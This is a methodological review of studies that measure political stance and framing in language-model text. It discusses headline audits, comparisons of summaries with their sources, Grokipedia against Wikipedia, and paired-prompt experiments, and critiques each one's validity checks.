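Human coders also need testing on chatbot text. In a known-frame check, researchers commission texts written in a given frame and see whether coders recognise it. If coders cannot find a frame that was included deliberately, they are unlikely to find it reliably in ordinary answers.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno (2025) asked GPT-4 and four smaller models to write a story, choose a Bible passage or describe a science fiction plot that evoked one of ten frames. Two annotators judged whether each of about 300 short texts evoked the intended frame. They agreed 88% of the time, and a third person settled the disagreements.

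| Intended frame | Texts that evoked it |
|---|---|
| Authority as a nurturing parent | 89% |
| Us versus them | 82% |
| Authority as a strict father | 70% |
| Information spreads like a virus | 56% |
| Information follows individual dispositions | 37% |

A low score could result from the model that wrote the texts, the annotators or the frame's definition. Asghari and Nenno thought in retrospect that "confirmation bias" would have been a better name for the lowest-scoring frame. The choice of model clearly mattered, since GPT-4's texts succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 55% for Vicuna, the weakest model.

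A check of chatbot answers would face two other problems. Asghari and Nenno had to remove giveaway words from some texts, such as "strict" in a strict father story, before testing whether models could recognise the frames. Some texts also evoked more than one frame. For example, a father who checks his child's homework fits both the strict and the nurturing parent.

Judging whether a text fits a named frame is easier than choosing from a full codebook. Kennedy, Imani and colleagues gave ten annotators a harder task than judging one named frame. The annotators labelled 500 articles as socialist, neutral or capitalist without knowing the instructions used to generate them, and with the ideological terms replaced by "BLANK". They identified the intended perspective in 75% of articles overall, but in 63% of Gemma's and 87% of Phi's. A gap like this between models could distort a comparison of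 them.

Checking the codes on stories or articles cannot validate them for two-sided answers. A suitable test would request answers about immigration in each frame, some in favour of immigration, some against and some balanced, and mix them with ordinary answers. If the codes are valid, coders should give the economic code to every answer written in the economic frame, whatever its position. Good results might still overstate how well coders identify frames in ordinary answers, because frames written on request are probably more obvious.

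### Comparing answers with the same stance

Suppose the codes pass these tests and Model X still uses economic frames more often than Model Y. We would still need to establish incremental validity, which is whether a framing measure adds any information beyond a stance score. The table shows how stance could account for the whole difference.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers neutral in stance | 50% | 87.5% |
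| Answers opposed to immigration | 50% | 12.5% |
| Economic frame among neutral answers | 20% | 20% |
| Economic frame among opposed answers | 60% | 60% |
| Economic frame among all answers | 40% | 25% |

Model X uses the economic frame more often only because it opposes immigration more often. Among neutral answers, the two models use it at the same rate, so coding frames has added no information beyond the stance scores.

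The direct test is to compare the frames two models use in answers already rated neutral in stance. The comparison should use only prompts to which both models gave neutral answers, because otherwise one model's neutral answers may come mostly from questions about wages and the other's from questions about asylum. It should also separate answers that present both sides from those that decline to discuss the issue, since both kinds are often labeled neutral.

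Errors in the stance scores can create a false positive. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, the average score from three language model judges correlated at 0.63 with human ratings on 100 answers from the condition where the judges agreed least. If judges mislabel some mildly anti-immigration answers as neutral, and Model X writes more of these, its "neutral" answers will contain more economic frames because of differences in stance that the scores missed. Testing only answers that several people independently rate as neutral would reduce this risk.

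A difference that remains would show that frame codes add information, though it alone would not show that either model is biased. Readers' reactions could help establish whether that information matters. Some of Stray and colleagues' participants complained that answers applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, an objection to framing that a stance score would not record. If people on one side consistently approved less of neutral answers with an economic frame, after accounting for length and quality, the frame codes would help explain a political reaction that the stance score could not.

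## Audits that code the frames in text models write from scratch

A researcher needs a stance score and frame codes for the same texts to find out whether two models that share a stance still frame an issue differently. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out an early method for collecting both from text that models write with little guidance. They divide framing into content (what a text mentions) and style (the attitude it expresses towards those things).

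### Stance and frames in generated headlines

Bang and colleagues tested eleven open models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Yi (Chinese and English) and Jais (Arabic and English). They prompted each model to write ten news headlines about a topic, without telling it to take a side. Ten of the 14 topics were policy issues, such as immigration and same-sex marriage, and the other four were political events or disputes, such as the Hong Kong protests. They collected 1,000 samples per topic from each model.

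The researchers chose headlines because a headline sets the tone for the article below it. But a headline has little room for a second point of view, so the results may not apply to the two-sided answers chatbots often give.

For the ten policy issues, software estimated each model's stance in four steps:

1. The model writes a set of headlines in favour of the policy and a set against it. These are the anchors.
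2. A program converts every headline into a list of numbers, so that it can measure how similar two headlines are in meaning.
3. For each ordinary headline, the program finds the most similar anchor on each side.
4. It averages those similarities over all the ordinary headlines and subtracts one average from the other.

stance score = average similarity to nearest anchor in favour − average similarity to nearest anchor against

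If the two averages were 0.80 and 0.57, the score would be 0.23, which Bang and colleagues would report as 23% support. They called a model neutral on an issue only if the difference was not statistically significant, which happened in 12 of 110 model-issue pairs. With so many headlines, though, even a small difference can be significant. On reproductive rights, five models were in favour, five against and one neutral, but the average score was only about 3%.

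Bang and colleagues coded content by having GPT-3.5 assign each headline to one or more of the fifteen categories in the Policy Frames Codebook. The prompt listed the categories without defining them, so it gave GPT-3.5 no rule for separating fairness from morality. They used other software to identify named entities, such as people, countries and courts. For each topic, they compared how often a model mentioned an entity with the average for all eleven models. They coded style with a sentiment classifier, which labelled each headline as positive, negative or neutral towards the entities in it.

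### Models that share a stance

The clearest differences in content, which a stance score alone would not reveal, were on same-sex marriage. Llama 2 7B and Yi 34B both scored as supportive, but Llama mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model, while Yi mentioned it far less often than average. Jais also scored as supportive, and it frequently mentioned the United Arab Emirates, which was not among the most common entities for Yi or the larger Llama 2 model.

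The codebook categories were less informative. The four models that Bang and colleagues chart framed same-sex marriage in broadly similar ways, and differed most on fairness and equality.

Some of the other findings largely repeat the stance score. Models that supported same-sex marriage were positive about same-sex couples and negative about bans. Several models that opposed the death penalty often mentioned Pope Francis, usually as someone calling for its abolition. These mentions show which authority the models relied on, but the headlines that contain them also express the models' opposition.

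The stance measure also depends partly on content, which makes it hard to hold stance constant. Llama 2 13B scored 23% in favour of same-sex marriage and the 7B version only 3.3%. To illustrate the gap, Bang and colleagues note that 32% of the larger model's headlines referred to legalisation, against 15% of the smaller model's. One of those headlines, "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States", accurately reports a court ruling, but it probably raised the model's score because it resembles headlines written in favour. A model that simply reported the ruling more often could therefore appear to support same-sex marriage more strongly.

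### Doubts about the anchors and codes

Bang and colleagues use headlines written by the model under test, for and against a policy, as anchors. Their method assumes that these headlines are equally strong, but they acknowledge that they might not be. Uneven anchors would shift the midpoint, as with other scales built from partisan texts. Bang and colleagues accepted this risk because models differ in the information they have about a topic, and a model's own anchors reflect that information. They also acknowledge that two anchors cannot represent an issue with more than two sides.

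They report no human check of the stance estimates or the frame codes, so we don't know how much of the variation in fairness frames came from the models and how much from GPT-3.5's coding. The entity software had an F1 of 91.7% on a standard test, but that score does not show how well it works on generated headlines.

Bang and colleagues compared the models with one another because they considered it too difficult to define what an unbiased headline should mention. Such a comparison misses tendencies that the models share. For example, the United States was the most mentioned entity in most models' headlines about immigration, although the prompt named no country.

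### Fixing the side in the prompt

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, used the same division between content and style but told the models which side to take. Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4 and DeepSeek wrote headlines for and against 11 topics, including blasphemy laws and the rights of religious minorities, in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. There are 1,000 headlines for each combination of model, language, topic and side, or about 440,000 in total.

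This design controls for stance better than the previous one, because every model writes the same number of headlines for each side. If one model uses more morality frames, it cannot be because it wrote more headlines opposing the policy. On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on morality frames, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek tended to use policy frames. On religious minorities, the four models used similar frames overall but varied most on morality and fairness.

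These results suggest that models can argue the same side in different ways. However, Nadeem and colleagues do not report checking whether the headlines took the requested side. The arguments a model uses when told to oppose the death penalty may also differ from what it emphasises when someone asks a neutral question.

In the main human check, native speakers judged whether a sample of headlines used correct language and made sense, and approved nearly all of them. That check did not cover the frames, which GPT-3.5 assigned. Nadeem and colleagues mention a human check with a kappa above 0.7, but give no figures for individual frames or languages. Without those figures, readers can't rule out that a difference between Urdu and Balochi headlines comes from GPT-3.5 being less accurate in Balochi. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with their entity and sentiment tools, which were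 trained mainly on English.

Their sentiment scores also depend heavily on which side the prompt assigns. DeepSeek's headlines scored 35% for positive tone when it argued in favour and −26% when it argued against, a difference that reflects the instruction more than the model.

Nadeem and colleagues also report "more authoritarian framing in regional languages", but they base this on a translated Political Compass Test, which measures stance. They also describe the test results inconsistently. In one passage they describe a shift towards authoritarian-right positions in Urdu, but in another they describe Urdu answers as more liberal and Pashto and Balochi answers as more conservative. The frame codes do not show whether framing was more authoritarian in regional languages, because the study again compared each model's frames only with those of the other models, and it compared regional languages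 with English only on the test.

### Choosing and changing quotations

A full article can show how a model divides space between two sides. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) had seven models write 10,850 news articles on 31 topics, some of which overlap, such as "abortion", "abortion rights" and "reproductive rights". For each set of articles, a model received ten invented interview statements. The mix ranged from one left-leaning and nine right-leaning statements to the reverse.

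Every mix of statements has a mirror image with the two sides swapped, so an even-handed model should write about as many left-leaning articles as right-leaning ones overall. This provides a baseline that does not depend on other models. The comparison is fair only if the statements on the two sides are equally persuasive. GPT-3.5 rewrote all the statements in the style of interviews, which Yoo and Shin acknowledge may have added bias.

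GPT-4o then scored each article, with negative numbers for the left and positive numbers for the right.

| Part of the article | Left | Neutral | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Overall direction of the article | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Each speaker quoted in line with their original view | −1 | – | +1 |
| Each speaker whose quotation now supports the other side | −3 | – | +3 |

An article counts as neutral only if its total is zero. For example, an article with a neutral headline and overall direction that accurately quotes two left-leaning speakers and one right-leaning speaker scores −1 and counts as left-leaning. No article that quotes an odd number of speakers can count as neutral, because each speaker adds an odd number and the headline and overall direction together add an even one.

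The prompt also discouraged neutrality by telling the model to act as a reporter who "does not strive for neutral coverage" and allowing it to omit statements that did not suit its position. Even when the statements were evenly divided, only 11% of articles counted as neutral on average, but the scoring rule and the prompt both lowered that figure.

Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt did not create the bias, partly because the models wrote unequal numbers of left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning articles. This test cannot support that conclusion, since a prompt that suppressed neutral articles would also make the numbers unequal. Differences between the models are better evidence, because all seven received the same instructions.

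The next table compares the articles with an earlier test in which the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement.

| Model | Chose the left statement | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles | Quotations that switched sides | Share of switches towards the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 51% | 37% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 49% | 47% | 33% | 52% |
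| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 49% | 46% | 36% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 49% | 46% | 34% | 53% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49% | 51% | 45% | 34% | 54% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73% | 48% | 41% | 33% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 95% | 62% | 35% | 34% | 67% |

GPT-4o chose the left-leaning statement almost every time, but the articles it wrote from mixed material were nearly evenly split, so the forced choice was a poor guide to its writing. The DeepSeek model leaned left in both tests. Its articles also leaned the same way as the minority of statements more often when that minority was left-leaning than when it was right-leaning, a gap of 25 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the gap was about −1 point.

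About a third of quotations reversed the speaker's position, so that someone who had opposed a policy might appear to support it. This is partly because the instructions required exact wording in direct quotations but also let models "combine, reorder, or rewrite statements" to fit their position. Attributing the opposite view to someone is closer to factual error than to framing. Choosing which speakers to quote is a better example of emphasis. Among quotations that kept the speaker's view, the DeepSeek model used 1,430 from the left and 1,046 from the right.

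Two people checked GPT-4o's scoring of 150 articles and almost always agreed with it (kappa of 0.98 for the final label). But all 150 articles were about immigration and written by one Qwen model. Also, according to the published scoring prompt, GPT-4o will receive a human label for the article's bias. If it did, the high agreement would mean little, although the surrounding description suggests that it received only the speakers' original sides.

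Yoo and Shin measured the stance of each article, so they didn't hold stance constant, and they didn't code frames such as economic or fairness. Their results show that models can select and distort material in ways that a quiz would not reveal, but not whether two articles with the same score frame an issue differently.

### Comparing models' wording with that of legislators

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) looked for political leanings in vocabulary. It adapted a method that the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro developed to measure slant in American newspapers, and used the language of Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress as its baseline.

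Rozado applied a chi-squared statistic to congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022 to find two-word phrases that one party used much more than the other. Rozado then removed phrases that are rare outside Congress or too common to be informative, and kept 1,000 for each party. The Democratic list includes "gun violence" and "voting rights", and the Republican list includes "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases".

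The next step was to compare how often a model and each party used these phrases. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the difference between two distributions, usually on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

wording score = divergence from Democrats − divergence from Republicans

A negative score means the model's wording is closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. Suppose there were only two phrases, "voting rights" and "tax increases", and Democrats used them in a ratio of 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80 and a model 60 to 40. The model's divergence would be about 0.035 from Democrats and 0.125 from Republicans, giving a score of −0.09.

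All 20 conversational models that Rozado tested were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Six base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, leaned the same way but less strongly. Rozado also included two models deliberately trained on partisan text. The left-wing model used many more Democratic phrases, but the right-wing model used only slightly more Republican phrases.

That last result raises doubts about where the neutral point lies. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget" or "marine corps". If so, ordinary writing with no political lean would still get a negative score.

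The prompts may have pushed in the same direction. One of the policy topics was voting rights, a phrase on the Democratic list that a model could hardly avoid in its answer. Most of the texts weren't about policy. Each model wrote 810 policy recommendations and 4,350 comments on public figures, such as senators and journalists.

Rozado tested the measure on a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated at 0.80 with political bias ratings from AllSides, a company that rates news media. This is good evidence that the measure can rank news outlets from left to right. But the correlation would be just as high if every score were too far to the left by the same amount, so it cannot show that zero is neutral. Apart from the two partisan models, Rozado did not repeat the test on model answers with known leanings.

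A single wording score also cannot show how a text favours one side. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, criticise earlier measures of media slant, including Gentzkow and Shapiro's, for this limitation. They used language models to code American television news from 2013 to 2025 for features such as blame, support for each party's views and inflammatory language. MSNBC and CNN attacked Republican views more than they supported Democratic ones, while Fox News supported Republican views more than it attacked Democratic ones. Two chatbots could get the same wording score even if one mostly praised Democratic policies and the other mostly criticised Republican ones.

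Rozado did not hold stance constant when comparing vocabulary. A model that recommends stricter gun laws will probably write about "gun violence", so its wording may reflect its position. Rozado had the data for a better test, because GPT-4o mini had labelled the same policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. If human coders confirmed the labels, comparing wording among only the centrist recommendations could show whether models use Democratic vocabulary without taking a Democratic position. Instead, Rozado averaged the wording score with the viewpoint labels, the sentiment towards public figures and the results of three political quizzes to produce a single ranking of bias.

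## Audits that compare model text with a source or reference text

When a model summarises a news article, researchers can check which of the article's points the model kept, dropped or reworded. A person's summary of the same article adds a second baseline, because people also have to leave things out.

The simplest measure compares the sentiment of a summary with that of its source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to label both texts as positive, negative or neutral, and reports the share of pairs whose labels differ. The study calls this a change of framing, but it is a change of sentiment. If a summary replaced a negative argument about fairness with a negative argument about prices, the measure would record no change.

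Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, counted how many of the morally loaded words that human annotators had marked in news articles remained in summaries of about 200 words. Llama-3-70B kept about 6 per summary with a plain request, and about 10 when the prompt listed the words and asked the model to preserve them. But when crowd workers rated how well the summaries preserved the moral passages they had highlighted, the average rose only from 3.15 to 3.33 out of 5, so the number of lost words is a rough measure of lost framing.

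Any short summary loses some of an article's emphasis, and neither measure shows how much loss is normal. Comparing the model's summary with a human summary of the same article helps to estimate this.

### Framing in one-sentence news summaries

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025; revised May 2026) used human summaries as the baseline. It analysed 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, generated by 27 systems. The articles come from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence human summary. Most of the systems are old, and they range from BART, T5 and GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early Claude and Llama models.

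A summary counts as framed if it presents the article through an identifiable interpretation, for example by using evaluative wording, assigning responsibility, or stressing some facts and omitting others, and as not framed if it reports the core event without such an interpretation. In one pair, the human summary reported a study's finding that burgers and sausages on sale in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat. The system's summary described a country "hit by a growing scandal" and mentioned neither the study nor the species. Entman would probably say the human summary also selects and emphasises, so "not framed" here means only that no interpretation stands out.

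Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) each labelled every summary, and the majority label became the final one. An expert in linguistics and framing analysis then labelled 320 randomly chosen model summaries. The majority labels agreed moderately well with the expert's (kappa 0.616).

About 53% of human summaries of political news were framed, as were about 31% of those on health and science. Nearly all the more capable models framed political news more often than humans did, and many of the larger ones also did so for health and science. Smaller models often framed their summaries less often than humans did, but Pastorino and Moosavi warn that a poor summary may be too incoherent to convey a frame.

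Systems with extra training on XSum framed less often than the same systems without it, by 8 to 19 percentage points. That training teaches a system to write like the BBC, whose summaries are also the baseline. So some of the other models' excess framing may come from the difference between BBC house style and ordinary model prose.

Length may also explain some of the result, since framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83. The correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19), though, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both averages are very long for one-sentence summaries. Either some systems wrote far more than a sentence, which would make the comparison with human summaries unfair, or the figures are character counts.

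### How the calibration works

Pastorino and Moosavi did not report the jury's raw rates. Among summaries that the jury called framed, the expert labels agreed in 77.8% of cases. Among those that the jury called not framed, the expert labels said "framed" in 16.3%. The researchers therefore counted each jury "framed" as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" as 0.163 of one:

reported rate = 0.778 × jury rate + 0.163 × (1 − jury rate)

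This simplifies to:

reported rate = 0.163 + 0.615 × jury rate

The calibration formula changes a jury rate of 40% to 41% and a jury rate of 80% to 66%, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to about 25. The reported rate always falls between 16.3% and 77.8%, even if none or all of a system's summaries are framed. A higher jury rate always gives a higher reported rate, so the formula cannot change the order of the systems. Yet Pastorino and Moosavi mention small differences in ranking between the raw and calibrated results, which they do not explain.

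This kind of calibration gives a good estimate for the whole pool of summaries from which the 320 came, but it is less suitable for comparing systems. When framing is rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the "framed" labels, so 0.778 will be far too high for a system that almost never frames.

Suppose a jury has sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 for every system, which is close to what the published figures imply. If half the summaries in the calibration sample are framed, the two weights are 0.80 and 0.20.

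| True framing rate | Jury rate | Reported rate with one set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 61% |

The calibrated rate is correct for the middle system, but calibration moves the other two systems' rates towards it and shrinks the true 60-point gap between them to 22 points. The raw jury rates are closer to the truth for both of those systems. The standard correction for sensitivity and specificity would recover all three true rates here.

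This error makes systems look too similar, so it does not undermine the finding that larger models frame more often than people do. A bigger threat to that finding is that the expert labelled only model summaries. If the jury tends to label fluent model prose as framing when it isn't, or to miss framing in the terse BBC style, the weights will not correct for this. The expert would need to label a sample of the human summaries as well.

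The quality of the expert labels is also uncertain. One person assigned them and consulted a second expert on doubtful cases, and the study reports no agreement score between people who coded independently. Without that score, the kappa of 0.616 is hard to interpret. It would be impressive if two experts working alone reached only 0.60, as coders of frames often do, but mediocre if they reached 0.90.

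### Summaries that move towards the centre

Other audits have measured the political lean of summaries and mostly found that they are more centrist than their sources. In a January 2026 study, Kennedy and colleagues tested nine models as raters of news articles and also had them summarise 1,000 articles, drawn in equal numbers from the left, centre and right according to AllSides labels. Each model wrote four short summaries of each article, instructed in turn to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary as left, centre or right. These labels classify ideology and don't use a frame codebook, so they don't show whether a summary stressed costs or fairness.

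When Gemini did not give a summary its intended label, it usually labelled it as centre and rarely as the opposite side. Grok 4 took a side most often, and Gemini recognised 95% of its intended left-leaning summaries and 83% of its intended right-leaning ones. For Qwen 3 14B, a smaller open model, the figures were 12% and 7%. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training may push models towards the centre, but they did not test this.

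The evidence for drift is weaker for the faithful summaries, which are closest to ordinary use. For the five commercial models, Gemini's label for the summary matched the source article's label in 41% to 44% of cases. But Gemini was nearly as inaccurate on full articles. On a separate balanced set, its kappa with AllSides was only 0.205, which corresponds to about 47% correct. The low match rate for summaries may therefore reflect Gemini's labelling errors, and summarising may have removed very little of the original lean.

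Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) found the opposite with a different classifier. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, they had 13 open models combine left, centre and right articles about the same event into one summary, then labelled the summaries with a small trained classifier. Centrist content was under-represented and partisan content over-represented in all three model families. Merging several articles is a different task from summarising one, but the conflicting results are also a reason to distrust how any single ideology classifier labels centrist text.

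Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, avoided part of this problem by scoring articles and summaries with the same tool. In February and March 2026, they used the built-in summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet to produce 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. GPT-5.2 rated the ideological bias of each article and summary from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right).

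| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% |

Averaged over the browsers, the summary was less biased than the article for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. About 95% of neutral articles received neutral summaries. The movement to the centre came mostly from Edge and, to a lesser extent, Chrome, while Comet's summaries leaned right almost exactly as often as the articles did.

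The summaries also toned down support for Republicans more often (41% of favourable articles) than criticism of them (23% of unfavourable ones). For Democrats, the two figures were nearly equal, at 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their summaries to find out why. Favourable articles tended to rely on positive framing, selective emphasis and one-sided quotation, which are easy to lose in a summary. Hostile articles more often consisted of substantive criticism, which an accurate summary has to report. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on few articles and may not apply to Edge, which introduced its text as a "neutral" summary for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

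The human check covered only 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2 matched an annotator's ideology rating 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.47, mainly because it confused neighbouring points on the scale. A one-point error can turn a mildly biased text into a neutral one, so the sizes of these shifts are less certain than the large sample suggests.

### Why a centrist summary can still be framed

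These results are compatible with Pastorino and Moosavi's finding in *Frame In, Frame Out* that model summaries contain more framing than human ones, because the two studies measured different properties against different baselines. The browser study used ideology labels, which record whether a text favours the left or the right, and compared summaries with the source articles. *Frame In, Frame Out* compared model summaries with human ones, and its "framed" label covers any interpretation that stands out, including one that favours neither party.

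An invented example about the minimum wage satisfies both findings.

| Text | Ideology | Framed? |
|---|---|---|
| An article that argues for a higher minimum wage | Left | Yes |
| Human summary: "Senators will vote on the minimum wage on Tuesday" | Centre | No |
| Model summary: "Senators face a bitter showdown over the minimum wage" | Centre | Yes |

The model's summary is more centrist than the article and contains more framing than the human summary. It replaces an argument about low pay with a story about political conflict.

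Compression can have this effect even when the model invents nothing. Xia and colleagues found that 11.7% of articles that expressed no fear had summaries that did. They read 70 articles for which this happened in all three browsers, usually because the summaries condensed a threat or criticism and dropped the hedges around it. An MSNBC article spent 20 paragraphs on whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend" payments from government savings, with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened by stating that the payments were almost certainly not coming. Another article reported that a fire was under control before explaining how it began. The summaries put the events in chronological order, so the danger came first.

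Such changes were still the exception, since the summaries reduced anger, negativity and fear more often than they introduced them. No study here scored the same summaries for both lean and framing, so the older systems in *Frame In, Frame Out* may have framed too often while current browsers do not. Researchers could settle this by having current models and journalists summarize the same articles under the same length limit, then having coders who don't know who wrote each summary record both its lean and its frames.

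### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its model Grok. Nearly all of Grokipedia's early pages shared a title with a Wikipedia page, so Wikipedia is a natural reference text, though it isn't neutral.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, from July 2026, compares 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government around the world. Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek models rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. On average, they rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased in either direction.

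The percentages depend heavily on the choice of judge. Claude rated only 25% of all articles as neutral and DeepSeek 87%, and alpha for the four judges was 0.403. The direction of the difference is more secure, because all four rated a larger share of articles as neutral on Wikipedia than on Grokipedia, including Grok (70% against 66%). The judges' definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the ratings on 100 pairs, 86% of the labels stayed the same. They have not yet compared the ratings with human ones.

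The study also linked the ratings to experts' scores for each politician's party. Grokipedia was relatively more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, by 0.23 points on the five-point scale for each standard deviation further right. Wikipedia was relatively more favorable to those whose parties support LGBT equality, by 0.17 points. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

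*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of American politicians and found a somewhat different pattern. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between the two. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography was further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, by 0.126 on average. For 590 Democrats, the average shift was almost exactly zero.

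The average lean of the Democrats' biographies did not change because both probabilities rose by about 0.04, which made the text more political in both directions. Shifts among individual Democrats also cancelled out. In November, Koch and Posztos compared the lean of biographies with the voting records of 1,022 current and former members of Congress. Biographies leaned further right as voting records became more conservative, and this increase was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies were therefore further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and the most conservative ones' were further right.

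This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Grokipedia describes socially liberal politicians less favorably, though the samples and measures differ. The classifier could rate a biography that dwells on a senator's liberal positions as left-leaning even if the biography doesn't flatter the senator. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing someone's position. Their example from the biography of Mike DeWine, Ohio's Republican governor, has this ambiguity. Both encyclopedias report that DeWine signed a law restricting abortion, but Grokipedia first calls DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability that the author supports conservatives is close to 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and close to 1 for Grokipedia's. "Pro-life" is the movement's own name for itself, so using it is a framing choice, but the added phrase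 also describes DeWine's position.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, came closer to coding frames. They used a language model to find the share of sentences in each page's introduction that praised the subject and the share that stressed conflict or controversy. Across 170 pages on American politics, the two encyclopedias' scores were moderately correlated (0.47 for praise and 0.41 for conflict). The pages on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth were among those with more praise and less conflict on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

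Praise is close to stance, so a stance score would probably detect much of that difference. The conflict score is more likely to capture framing that a stance score misses, because an introduction can leave out a politician's controversies without praising anyone. Hadad and colleagues did not score the pages' political position, so they could not test either point. Their pages also come from Grokipedia's first version, whose articles on members of government were more than twice as long as those in the version that *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* examined.

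## Experiments that swap the side or the wording of a request

A reference text such as Wikipedia has its own leanings. Researchers can avoid that problem by using paired prompts. They send the same model two requests that differ only in the party, group or country named, and compare the replies.

Suppose one person asks a chatbot to explain the Democratic Party's minimum wage plan and another asks about the Republican Party's. The chatbot explains the first plan plainly but adds three sentences of criticism to the second. A researcher can call this unequal without deciding how much criticism a neutral answer should contain, because whatever the right amount is, the chatbot did not apply it to both parties.

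The main objection is that the facts may support one side of a pair more than the other. If most economists rejected one plan but were divided over the other, an accurate answer would include more criticism of the first, and equal treatment would mislead the reader.

### Pairs with unequal facts

Pairs from real politics almost always differ in more than their political side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a study from May 2026, pairs Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and gun control with Second Amendment rights. The two presidents have different records, and gun control is a policy while the Second Amendment is part of the US Constitution. Even a perfectly fair model would write somewhat different texts about the two halves of each pair.

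One reply is to score features that the facts should not affect. For example, a president's poor record can justify more criticism but not a refusal to write about that president. Another reply is to use many pairs, in the hope that factual differences favouring the left on some topics will balance those favouring the right on others. This balance is hard to check, and a careless choice of pairs could easily upset it.

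Researchers can also use fictional conflicts, as *Poli-Bias* did in August 2026. Each prompt describes one country's forces violating international law, and a second prompt swaps the two countries. The year, the generic place names (such as "Eastville") and every other detail stay the same. The study used 61 scenarios, written with help from researchers in international law. It asked seven open models to classify the act, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target, which produced 5,600 pairs of answers.

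Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions, for a maximum of 15:

- framing, meaning loaded or neutral language
- severity, or how serious the harm seems
- argumentation, or the depth of the reasoning
- normative reasoning, meaning the consistent use of legal standards
- attribution, or who gets the responsibility

Two long answers always differ a little, so the study included controls. Half of its 32 country pairs were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half paired either real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, or fictional ones, such as Estrygon and Barataria. A model has no political associations with Estrygon, so uneven treatment of it must have another cause. As a further check, the researchers kept the countries the same and reworded only the opening sentence.

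All seven models treated pairs of countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the control pairs. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Swapping the countries gave scores 1.24 points higher than rewording the opening sentence for pairs in conflict or tension, and 0.57 points higher for the controls. Total scores for the pairs in conflict or tension were between 2.87 and 4.96, so a good part of each total was ordinary inconsistency.

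The controls also changed which kind of bias looked most important. Argumentation had the highest raw score, at 1.18 out of 3, but it still scored 0.94 when only the opening sentence changed. Framing showed the largest average increase from the controls to the countries in conflict or tension (0.31), followed by attribution (0.25) and severity (0.24). Without controls, the researchers might have concluded that the models mainly argued better for one country than for another.

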